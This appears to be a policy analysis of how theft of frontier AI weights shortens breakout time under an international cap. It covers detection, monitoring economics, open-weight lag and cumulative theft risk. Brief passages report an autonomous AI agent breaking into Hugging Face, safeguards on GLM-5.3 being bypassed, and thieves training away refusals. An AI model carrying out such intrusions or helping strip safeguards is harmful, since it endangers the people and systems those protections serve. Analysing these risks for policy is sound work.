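In a 2024 online discussion, one participant imagined a country, X, with a model that could automate 90% of AI research tasks. Using all its chips, X could train a much better model in four months and a roughly superintelligent one in another four. A rival, Y, obtains the weights of X's original model but has only a fifth as many chips, so each step takes it 20 months and it reaches superintelligence in 40. Without the weights, Y would first have needed about 18 months to build an equivalent model, so the theft cuts its total from about 58 months to 40.

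The theft hurts X more than those 18 months suggest, because X does not know how fast Y can move. X's estimate for Y ranges from 5 to 80 months, so after the theft X can count on only five. Without the theft, X could add at least the 12 months that Y would need to catch up, for a total of about 17. The participant thought that in 17 months X could put more than half its chips into safety research and negotiate with Y about verification and sharing power. With only five months, each side would fear that the other might win, and both would race.

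The scenario assumes that a project with a fifth of the chips takes five times as long, which is close to the sceptics' view of research. By the same rule, the example project would need 80 months, or 6.7 years, if X were a company with a million chips. A second participant expected that a model able to do most AI research would let training use far less compute, which would make 20 months per step an overestimate. The scenario's author also accepted that theft would matter less if the remaining steps to a catastrophic model took a huge amount of compute.

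### Limits on researchers and on training

An agreement can restrict AI research partly because few people can do it well, so inspectors can track them and interview them about their work. Barnett argues that such restrictions would be "far less effective" once AI systems can automate the research. A project with a stolen model that can do this would need people only to run its data centre and direct the work, and few of them would have to be well known.

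Limits on training would also become less effective. Barnett points out that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress "through inference alone", without anyone training a large model in the meantime. Inspectors watching for big training runs might find nothing until the project was ready for its final run.

The resulting algorithms would undermine any limit set in plain FLOP. The MIRI draft bans most training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run at that limit could reach the example's forbidden level after about 12 years. If they improve tenfold a year, it could do so in less than six. The draft's limit on unmonitored clusters would weaken in the same way. If the better algorithms leaked to a group with 16 H100s, its breakout time would fall from a little over 14 years to about seven and a half.

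Governments could respond by monitoring inference as well as training. They would have to check that large data centres weren't running AI research, and find and watch even small clusters that could hold the model. Barnett thinks this may prove prohibitively difficult and that it would cost far less never to train such a model. Barnett also expects strong incentives to build one, because the danger of automated research is less obvious than that of a model that can do harm directly.

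The phrase "through inference alone" implies that AI research doesn't depend on large experiments, which is disputed. If it does, a stolen model on a small cluster will make little progress, and inspectors who can find big clusters will still find the projects that matter. Barnett's argument about people is stronger because it holds either way. Even a project that needs many chips for experiments would no longer have to recruit experts whose absence other governments might notice.

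## Checking whether the remaining time allows detection and response

A breakout time is long enough if other governments can discover the breach, agree on a response and carry it out before the project succeeds. After a theft, an agreement passes this test if

breakout time after the theft > time to detect + time to decide + time to act + allowance for error

According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), American officials preparing a 1989 assessment for the START nuclear arms treaty distinguished between collecting information, judging how much the cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) calls detection early if it comes before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. By that standard, the deadline for detection depends on how fast the violator is moving, so it can't be set as a fixed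 number of months.

Suppose the example project steals the best permitted model and uses it to raise its yearly algorithmic gain from 3 to 10. The table first allows for an estimate that is three times too long, the error the September 2026 proposal is meant to guard against. It then sets aside six months for deciding and acting, an assumed figure like the project's other numbers. In the last row, the project immediately trains the stolen model further.

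| Forbidden level, as a multiple of the permitted level | Estimated breakout time after the theft | If the estimate is three times too long | Left for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 100 | 31 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 19 months | 6 months | under 2 weeks |
| 2 | 4.8 months | 1.6 months | none |

If governments needed a full year to respond, only the thousandfold margin would leave any time for detection, about ten weeks.

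Governments can look for the theft, the covert project or both. If they discover only the theft, they know that breakout time has fallen but not where the model has gone. If they discover only a hidden data centre, they know where to inspect, but they may think breakout is years away when it is only months away, because they don't know about the stolen weights.

### Evidence of a theft

A thief who copies weights over a network has to send out a large file, which a company may notice if it limits and monitors its outgoing traffic. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years to send at 5 kilobits a second. A one-terabyte model would take about 50 years at that speed, but only 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. Sending the one-terabyte model over a month would take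 only 3 megabits a second, roughly one video stream, which is easy to miss in a large company's traffic. An insider who carries the weights out on a storage drive leaves no network record.

Public information gives little basis for estimating how long a theft would go unnoticed, partly because victims don't always announce thefts. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, researchers learned from security officials and data-centre operators that intellectual property had been stolen from a leading American technology company's AI data centre.

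Another incident became public faster. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for better rules on sharing such information. The five-day gap is between two public statements, so it doesn't show how quickly anyone noticed the attack. A spy agency would also try much harder to stay hidden.

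### Evidence of a covert project

A data centre with 100,000 H100s, the size of the example project, draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). That is a large load on a power grid, but a government could generate the power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. In Plan A's scenario, the covert project is under a hydroelectric dam. Performance per watt also improves about 1.6-fold a year, so the same capacity in chips two years newer would draw about 51 megawatts.

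Satellites can pick out a large data centre by its cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. But it needs cooling towers or chillers that are very unusual on a building that small. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In a test the paper cites, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

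That test covered sites that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with active concealment, inspectors could not rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the larger one would be difficult. Their figure for ordinary sites comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

A project is easiest to see when its chips are gathered at one large site, and it could delay that stage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The example project could therefore work on algorithms at a hundred sites of 1,000 chips each and gather the chips only for its final one-year run. In the 43-month case, there would be a large site for inspectors to find only in the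 last 12 months. But a hundred sites need more staff and more front companies than one, and some ideas need large tests.

Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint and the research needs relatively few chips. Much of the search would therefore focus on people. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect intelligence agencies to watch for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes, and to investigate unexplained new buildings and possible front companies. Scher would add interviews, searches of files and computers, and rewards for whistleblowers. The rewards would be modelled on an American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

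In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes ready to use now, but note that their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. If each person in a covert project has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 63% with 200 people and under 10% with 20. A stolen model that does most of the research could let a project use fewer people, making it harder to discover as well as faster.

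Inspectors would be most likely to detect a project that took its chips from registered data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest a register of chips, with random checks on whether the owners still have them. If the example project diverted 100,000 registered chips, checking one in every 10,000 each year would almost certainly reveal that some were missing. A careful cheat would therefore use chips that were never registered, so detection would depend mostly on the first count of existing chips.

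### From a finding to a response

These studies mostly grade methods by the size of site they can find or by how soon governments could deploy them. These grades are useful for designing inspections, but they don't provide the figure in months that the test requires.

Some of the methods don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a government could get around both the checks built into chips and the devices attached to chips until engineers make substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They rate whether governments could verify an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies as "No" today and "Maybe" in five years. An agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on spies, satellites, whistleblowers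 and inspectors.

A finding may also be ambiguous. One critic of Plan A points out that somebody still has to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error or evidence of a covert project. Governments can also hesitate for political reasons. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which that state cannot refuse, and that no member has ever used this power.

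How long a government needs to act depends on the response it chooses. The September 2026 proposal *AI breakout time* includes attacks on data centres among the measures a robust pause would need, and a government must locate a covert project before it can attack it. A government that plans only to restart its own AI development can act sooner, because it needs convincing proof of cheating but not the project's location. However, this response leaves the covert project running and resumes the race.

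### How long a follower needs to catch up

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled an agreement that relies on this second response. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, but the follower secretly continues. To keep its lead, the leader must discover the cheating and restart before the follower catches up. This deadline comes earlier than breakout as defined so far, because the follower only has to reach the level at which the leader paused, not a forbidden capability above it.

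The follower makes progress through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. Let a be the progress it makes each month on its own, G the gap between the two countries, and δ the share of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month. The gap then shrinks at a rate of

a + δ × G

Starting from a gap of G₀, the follower catches a halted leader after

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δ × G₀ ÷ a

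The number u compares borrowed progress with the follower's own at the moment the leader halts. Gan takes the six-month lead and a catch-up time of 12 months from the AI Futures Project. They fit together if u is about 3.9, which means that borrowed ideas initially supply 80% of the follower's progress and close about 13% of the gap each month:

ln(4.9) ÷ 0.1325 ≈ 12 months

Catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lead, because the follower has fewer ideas left to copy as it closes the gap. It would take six months if borrowed ideas kept arriving at their initial rate, and 29 months with no borrowed ideas. In the model, the follower closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. The 12 months is an input, so the formula explains that figure but isn't independent evidence for it.

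### Why the window shrinks during a pause

A pause stops the training of stronger models, but it may still let companies build data centres. Gan assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months and that four times the capacity doubles the pace of research. The follower's own research is therefore twice as fast after one year of pause and four times as fast after two. Borrowed ideas don't arrive any faster, so doubling the pace of the follower's research cuts its catch-up time by less than half.

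The fuller model, which includes this growth, gives the figures below. The monitoring column shows how likely inspectors must be to discover cheating in order to deter it.

| Months into the pause when cheating starts | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
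| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

The visible gap between the two countries is the same in every row. An inspection system designed to detect cheating within ten months is good enough at the start, but if the follower begins cheating after a year, the follower will already have overtaken the leader by the time the cheating is detected. Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens over time, or an earlier planned restart.

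The decline depends on the growth in computing capacity. In Gan's equations, an agreement that held the follower's research capacity constant would also hold its catch-up time constant. The MIRI draft's limits on chips and research are meant to achieve something close to this, while Plan A would let chip stocks grow.

### How much monitoring the parties would pay for

Gan then asks whether both countries would accept enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. The model gives each outcome a value for each country, combining the chance of survival, a share of strategic control and the cost of development:

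| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| The country cheats and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| The country waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Inspectors make discoveries at random, at an average rate of m per month. If the response window is w months, a cheat escapes detection with probability e^(−m × w) and gets 3.2. Otherwise the other country restarts and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

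3.2 × e^(−m × w) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−m × w)) ≤ 2.5

which simplifies to

m × w ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.383

A shorter window therefore requires more frequent findings. But monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race. That limits m to 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The shortest window that satisfies both conditions is

0.383 ÷ 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months

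The follower's catch-up time falls to this critical window 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the parties lose more from the monitoring needed to deter cheating than they gain from the agreement. The pause in Plan A would last five years.

The date is sensitive to the cost of monitoring and to any delay between a discovery and the leader's restart. The table shows the last month in which an agreement with a planned pause of 36 months holds.

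| Cost of monitoring | No delay | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | never | never | never |

The 31.8 figure is the point where the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up. At the baseline cost, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. If computing capacity doubles every three months instead of six, the last date falls from month 18.9 to 10.9. Doubling the time that AI would need at full speed to go from automated engineering to surpassing all human scientists hardly changes that date.

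The 6.9-month window is a standard for deterrence, which is a weaker test than the one at the start of this section. At the beginning of the pause, the required rate of 0.032 findings a month means one finding every 31 months on average. A government that cheated then would have a 32% chance of being discovered in time. In the model, that is enough to deter a rational government, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut its chance of success to 10%, inspectors would need about 0.19 findings a month, or one every five months. That is more than three times the rate the two countries would pay for, so they could have good reason to sign an agreement under which inspectors would probably not discover an actual breach in time.

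Gan chose the game's values for illustration and writes that no evidence guides the ones for survival and control. Small changes to these values can alter how long the agreement lasts. If the leader expected 55% of strategic control after a race instead of 50%, the agreement would last only until month 10.8, because the follower would have less to gain from cooperating.

The assumed risk of catastrophe matters even more. The game uses 40% if both countries race, but Gan's own simulation of the same scenario gives 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart a race, so its threat to respond isn't credible at first. Safety research during the pause later makes the threat credible by making a race less dangerous, but the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. These assumptions affect the month 18.9 estimate much more than the general result that growing computing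 capacity shortens the response window.

### If the follower steals the leader's model

Gan's paper doesn't model weight theft, so applying it to theft is an inference. A follower that steals the leader's best model and can run it closes the capability gap at once. Its situation then resembles Gan's cases where the two countries have equal capability and equal computing capacity.

If drawing level is decisive, the response window is zero. The follower has what it needs on the day of the theft, and no amount of monitoring afterwards can deter it. If the follower has to get ahead of the leader by a certain distance, some time remains. Gan measures this distance, Δ, in months of progress at the full speed possible when the pause began. It corresponds to the margin between the permitted level and the forbidden capability. For a 12-month distance, a country that starts cheating d months into the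 pause needs

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d ÷ 12)) months

| Decisive lead (Δ) | Window at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (drawing level is enough) | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 6 months | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | never |
| 12 months | 12.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18.0 | 11.2 | 6.5 | 22.8 |

An 18-month lead covers all the progress from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Even with that lead, the window after two years is shorter than the critical 6.9 months. A verified commitment to joint safety research could keep an agreement worthwhile for longer, but it would not lengthen the window.

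These figures are too pessimistic for a thief with few chips, because they assume that it has as much computing capacity as the leader. Gan's equations can be adjusted for this by dividing the thief's research pace by the square root of its shortage. For a decisive lead of 12 months, the windows become:

| Thief's computing capacity | Window at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
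| Equal to the leader's | 12 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| One tenth | 25 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.7% | 37 months | 27 months | 19 months |

The last row matches the follower in Gan's main example, whose own research is as productive as if it had 1.7% of the leader's capacity. The adjustment assumes that the stolen model speeds up research equally for everyone and that the thief's capacity keeps growing as fast as the leader's. A project with a fixed stock of hidden chips would be slower.

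A leader that is overtaken during a pause may not lose the final race either. In Gan's main example without theft, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader after 12 months. Even if the leader stays paused for the full 36 months, it restarts with far more computing capacity, and its AI still surpasses human scientists first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy and must rely on its own research, which runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. Overtaking is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use its better AI before the leader catches up.

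Stealing the weights would not change that order for the same follower. By Gan's equations, the follower would need about 47 months to surpass human scientists, even if it started level with the leader on the first day. A thief with as much computing capacity as the leader would need 18 months, finishing halfway through the pause.

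## Why a stolen model stays at the top when the frontier is frozen

Companies in a race replace their best models every few months, so a stolen copy is soon outdated. Under a cap, nobody may build a better model, so the copy can match the best lawful models for years.

### How quickly a race overtakes a stolen model

A stolen model gives the thief no advantage once an equally good open-weight model is out, because anyone can download that one. The release dates of open-weight models can therefore be used to date the decline in a stolen model's value. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first release of a closed model that scored as high on an index of benchmarks and the day the open weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind. Its weights came out on 4 November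 2026, and it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. Four other flagship open-weight models since 2024 were between 71 and 175 days behind.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks AI models can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. The best open models it tested were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

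The lag also grows between releases. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because no better open model had appeared. The same effect helps explain the lag that Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI published that figure in October, when the leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been public for almost two months.

Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to a published test, so the longer gap may be the better guide to unfamiliar work such as AI research. All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. A thief who copied one of those would stay ahead of open models for longer.

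### The same theft under a cap

Suppose a thief copied Fable 5.1 on the day of its release. The table compares what followed with what would have followed if an agreement had capped capability at that model's level on the same day. The last two rows assume that effective compute at the frontier keeps growing fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier calculations.

| Date | In a race | Under the cap |
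|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | The stolen model is the best one released | It is the best one permitted |
| 23 October 2026 | Three newer models score higher | It is still joint best |
| 4 November 2026 | Anyone can download a model as good | It is still joint best |
| September 2027 | The best models have 15 times its effective compute | It is still joint best |
| September 2029 | The best models have about 3,400 times its effective compute | It is still joint best, unless the cap has risen |

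The October entry uses Epoch AI's index. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) list GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol above Fable 5.1, which had been released less than eight weeks earlier.

To keep a stolen model level with the frontier, an agreement would have to cap capability itself or stop nearly all research into better algorithms. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on training compute alone would not pause AI development, because developers would still improve their data and algorithms. With a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, the stolen model would still fall behind, though about two and a half times more slowly than in a race.

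The thief's advantage also depends on whether the agreement lets developers publish the weights of models at the permitted level. If it does, someone will probably do so within months, and the thief will lose the advantage. But that wouldn't restore the breakout time, because every covert project could then start from the permitted level without stealing anything. If the agreement keeps those weights secret, as Plan A would, the thief keeps the advantage.

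### How the same weights become more useful

A thief can get more out of the same weights each year as the supply of chips grows. With twice the chips, the example project could run about 312,000 copies of its stolen model instead of 156,000. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If an agreement lets this growth continue, as Plan A would, a covert project has more chips to divert and other governments have less time to respond to a breach.

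Running the model should also become cheaper. Bogaart and colleagues note that inference can improve much more than the raw speed of the chips suggests. With performance per watt improving 1.6-fold a year, a project that bought new chips after five years could do about ten times as much work on the same power.

Market prices have fallen even faster, but they are a poor guide to a thief's costs. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. Much of that saving comes from switching to another model, and a thief has only the stolen one. The thief could get some of the saving by distilling the stolen model into a smaller one.

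Better tools can also make up for a weaker model. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes Locus, Intology's software for organising a model's work on research tasks. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI can improve an open-weight model through further training, Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% without special tools and 44.7% with Locus. The stronger Fable 5 scored 41.8%. A covert project would want this skill, and anyone who later obtained such tools could use them with weights stolen years before.

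The thief could also train the model further. Further training gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 roughly four months' worth of frontier progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a 3-trillion-weight, further-trained version of July's Kimi K3 (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot made it by using substantially more reinforcement learning on the same base model (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, which puts it level with the best closed models of about late April. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the best of 1 September.

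A thief would lack Moonshot's training tasks and might have fewer chips, so it would probably gain less. But under a cap, any such gain would put the stolen model above every lawful one.

### Who gains from a theft under a cap

A government whose companies already have a model at the permitted level would gain little from stealing an equally good one, at most a few skills their own model lacks and some clues about its design.

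Laggards have more to gain from stealing a model, especially if the agreement stops them from catching up lawfully. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the agreement lets Chinese companies catch up, a theft gives them a one-time gain of about seven months. If it freezes each company at its current level, theft is their only way to reach the leader's level, and the advantage lasts as long as the freeze.

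States outside the agreement could gain years by stealing a frontier model. Bogaart and colleagues find that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. A country with a small part of that 18% might be unable to train a frontier model for a long time, but it would have enough chips to run one.

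Criminals have too few chips for the kind of breakout in the example, but they could do harm immediately. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so they have an interest in the comparison. A stolen Claude model would lose most of that protection. The thief would train away its refusals and escape the monitoring, filters and account bans that, as AISI notes, require control over access to the model.

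### New models to steal in a race

A race would give thieves more dangerous models to steal. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that the real risk to American interests is the theft of models that companies use internally and haven't released. In a race, those models keep improving. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the leading companies will reach the example's forbidden level, a thousand times the permitted one, in about two and a half years. A thief could then copy the forbidden capability without further work. Under the cap, the example project would need about 3.6 years to reach that level, even if a stolen model raised its algorithmic gain to a factor of 10 a year.

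So the objection is a good reason to prefer a cap to a race, even though a stolen model lasts longer under the cap. But one theft is enough under a cap, while a thief in a race would need about nine successful thefts to stay within four months of the frontier for three years, and could be caught each time.

### Defences against a model that doesn't change

A frozen frontier also gives defenders time to run their own lawful copy of the model against their software and fix the flaws it finds. Anthropic tried this on a small scale in April 2026, when it gave selected security teams access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues report that the teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had access to similar models.

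The teams had less than five months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Z.ai considered the model so good at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A cap that lasted for years would give defenders much longer if the strongest weights stayed secret.

Defenders would still not be safe from a model that never improved, because software keeps changing and every published fix shows attackers where a flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. Defenders would have to deliver fixes faster as well as find more flaws.

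Better software security also does not stop a model from doing AI research in a hidden data centre. The passage of time therefore reduces the danger from criminals much more than the danger from a covert project.

### How long the cap and the chips last

A stolen model stays at the top only while the cap holds. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that they mostly provide for a single member's withdrawal and never set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing it. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. If a major power left and resumed training, the stolen model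 would start to fall behind, as it would in a race. The parties could also deliberately make it fall behind by raising the cap together.

A state outside the agreement could overtake the thief too. In the case Finke uses to choose the notice period, a state that was far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. Once the state could train at that limit, it might also train beyond it.

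The thief also needs working chips. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 3 terabytes at one byte per weight, so holding it in memory requires at least 38 H100s. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up 1.5 terabytes, still slightly more than the memory of the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. A small group would have to compress the model further or run it more slowly from ordinary computer memory.

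A large covert project has more chips to spare. If a tenth of the example project's chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have about 59,000 after five years. These losses would slow its research but not stop it from using the model.

### Whether better security encourages racing

The same comparison suggests an argument against protecting weights too well. If a rival can steal the winning model soon after it is built, winning a race brings only a short lead, and losing is less of a disaster. Suppose the winner would lead by twelve months with perfect security but by only two if the loser stole its model. Perfect security would then add ten months to the winner's lead, giving both sides more reason to race because winning would be more valuable and losing would be worse.

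Theft can also reassure a rival. In a 2024 online discussion, one participant argued that countries race harder when they can't tell how far ahead the other side is. A country that thinks there is a 30% chance its opponent is well ahead may spend more to be safe, and the opponent will notice and do the same. The participant thought it might be best for the major powers to have access to each other's best models, so that they wouldn't have to guess.

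Another participant replied that companies build these models mainly for commercial reasons and that the prospect of theft doesn't deter them much. Weak security might also start a race rather than prevent one. In the reply's scenario, an American company builds a model that makes AI research ten times as fast, and China steals it immediately. The US government then secures the company, but China's research is now faster too, so the United States rushes to build something much stronger. If security had been good from the start, the United States would have had a larger lead and could have used some of it to slow down or negotiate.

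A government could also show a rival its model's capabilities without handing over the weights, for instance by letting the rival question the model over a network. The rival would have to trust that this was the government's strongest model and that nobody had weakened it for the test. But theft is a dangerous way to get the same information, because a spy who steals a model, unlike one who counts warheads, also brings home the capability itself and a tool for building the next model.

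The argument that security encourages racing is strongest when there is no agreement and each side expects the other to race. Under a cap that inspectors can check, a company can't lawfully pull ahead, so protecting its weights doesn't make winning more valuable. Security could still encourage secret racing if the parties expected the agreement to collapse, because it would help a country that had cheated keep its lead for longer.

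## How long weights must stay secure under a multi-year cap

In a race, a company usually has to protect a model's weights for less than a year, after which their theft matters little. Under a cap, the same weights may need protection for five years or even decades. Even a small yearly chance of theft becomes large over such a period.

### When a theft stops mattering

The required period starts on the day a developer finishes training a model, because the weights are worth stealing from then on. It ends when the model is obsolete or when defences have caught up with the harm it could do. Better defences help mainly against criminals, so for breakout the period lasts until the model is obsolete:

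required period = time from training to the start of the cap + length of the cap + time after the cap until the model is obsolete

In a race with no cap, a model is obsolete once an open-weight model matches it. If a company uses a new model internally for three months, and open-weight models catch up four months after its release (Epoch AI's average), its weights must stay secure for seven months. With the longer lags measured on private benchmarks, the period is about a year. *'It's a hurricane warning'* (Nickel and Miller, 2026) similarly said in June that the United States had at most six to twelve months before China could compete with its newest models.

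Plan A's pause alone lasts five years. Before the pause, the rising ceiling gradually makes older stolen models obsolete, but a model trained just before it begins needs protection for all five years. The halt in the MIRI draft could last for decades. Many of the models it leaves in use have public weights and need no protection, but the weights of the strongest private models would have to stay secret until the halt ended, unless the parties destroyed every copy.

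A theft late in a cap is less useful for breakout, because the thief may run out of time. Suppose the example project starts on the first day of a five-year pause, and the forbidden level is a thousand times the permitted one. Its algorithms improve threefold a year until it steals the model and tenfold a year afterwards. If the theft comes s years into the pause, the project finishes after

s + ln(396 ÷ 3^s) ÷ ln(10) + 1 years

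This is under five years only if s is below about 2.7, so a theft in the second half of the pause would probably come too late to help the project. Under a longer cap, a late theft is more likely to help. If limits on research hold the project's yearly gain to 1.5, the project would take almost 16 years without a theft, and a model stolen in roughly the first 14 could speed it up.

### How yearly risks add up

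If the chance of theft is p in each year, and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one theft in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Yearly chance of theft | 7 months | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 1% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 3% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 6% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 12% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

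To keep the risk over ten years to 10%, the parties need a yearly risk of about 1%.

If a company in a race faces a 5% yearly risk of theft, it also has a 23% chance of losing a model within five years. But the stolen model soon becomes obsolete, so the chance that a thief holds a current model on any given day is only about 3%. Under a cap, that chance rises every year.

These figures are the combined risk for everyone who holds weights at the permitted level, and a thief can succeed by stealing from only the least careful one. If 24 companies held such weights, as Plan A would allow, and each had an independent 1% risk of theft a year, the chance that at least one lost its weights would be 21% a year. To keep the chance of any theft over ten years to 10%, each company would have to hold its own risk to about 0.04% a year, or one theft in roughly 2,300 years.

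The yearly risk of theft won't stay constant. With a 5% risk in the first year, the chance that the weights are stolen within ten years is 20% if the yearly risk falls by a fifth each year, and 76% if it rises by a fifth each year.

The risks in different years are also not independent. An undiscovered flaw or a disloyal employee in one year will often still be there the next, and good security also tends to last. Suppose the parties don't know whether their security is strong, with a 1% yearly risk of theft, or weak, with a 9% risk, and think each equally likely. The risk in the first year is 5%, as before, but the total is 35% instead of 40% over ten years, and 52% instead of 64% over twenty. The total is lower because much of the risk falls repeatedly on the same weak system, and a second theft of the same weights adds little.

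The parties would struggle to learn from experience which kind of security they had, because a decade without known break-ins could mean that nobody broke in or that nobody noticed. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a 2024 talk by the head of the research group Palisade, gives a reason for pessimism. It compares leaked target lists from the US National Security Agency with publicly known break-ins and finds that most of the targets don't appear among them.

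### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It has five levels, each defined by the attackers a company should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more skilled groups |
| 2 | Most opportunistic professionals, such as ransomware gangs |
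| 3 | Organised crime groups and some insiders |
| 4 | Most state attackers, unless a leading state makes the theft a priority |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

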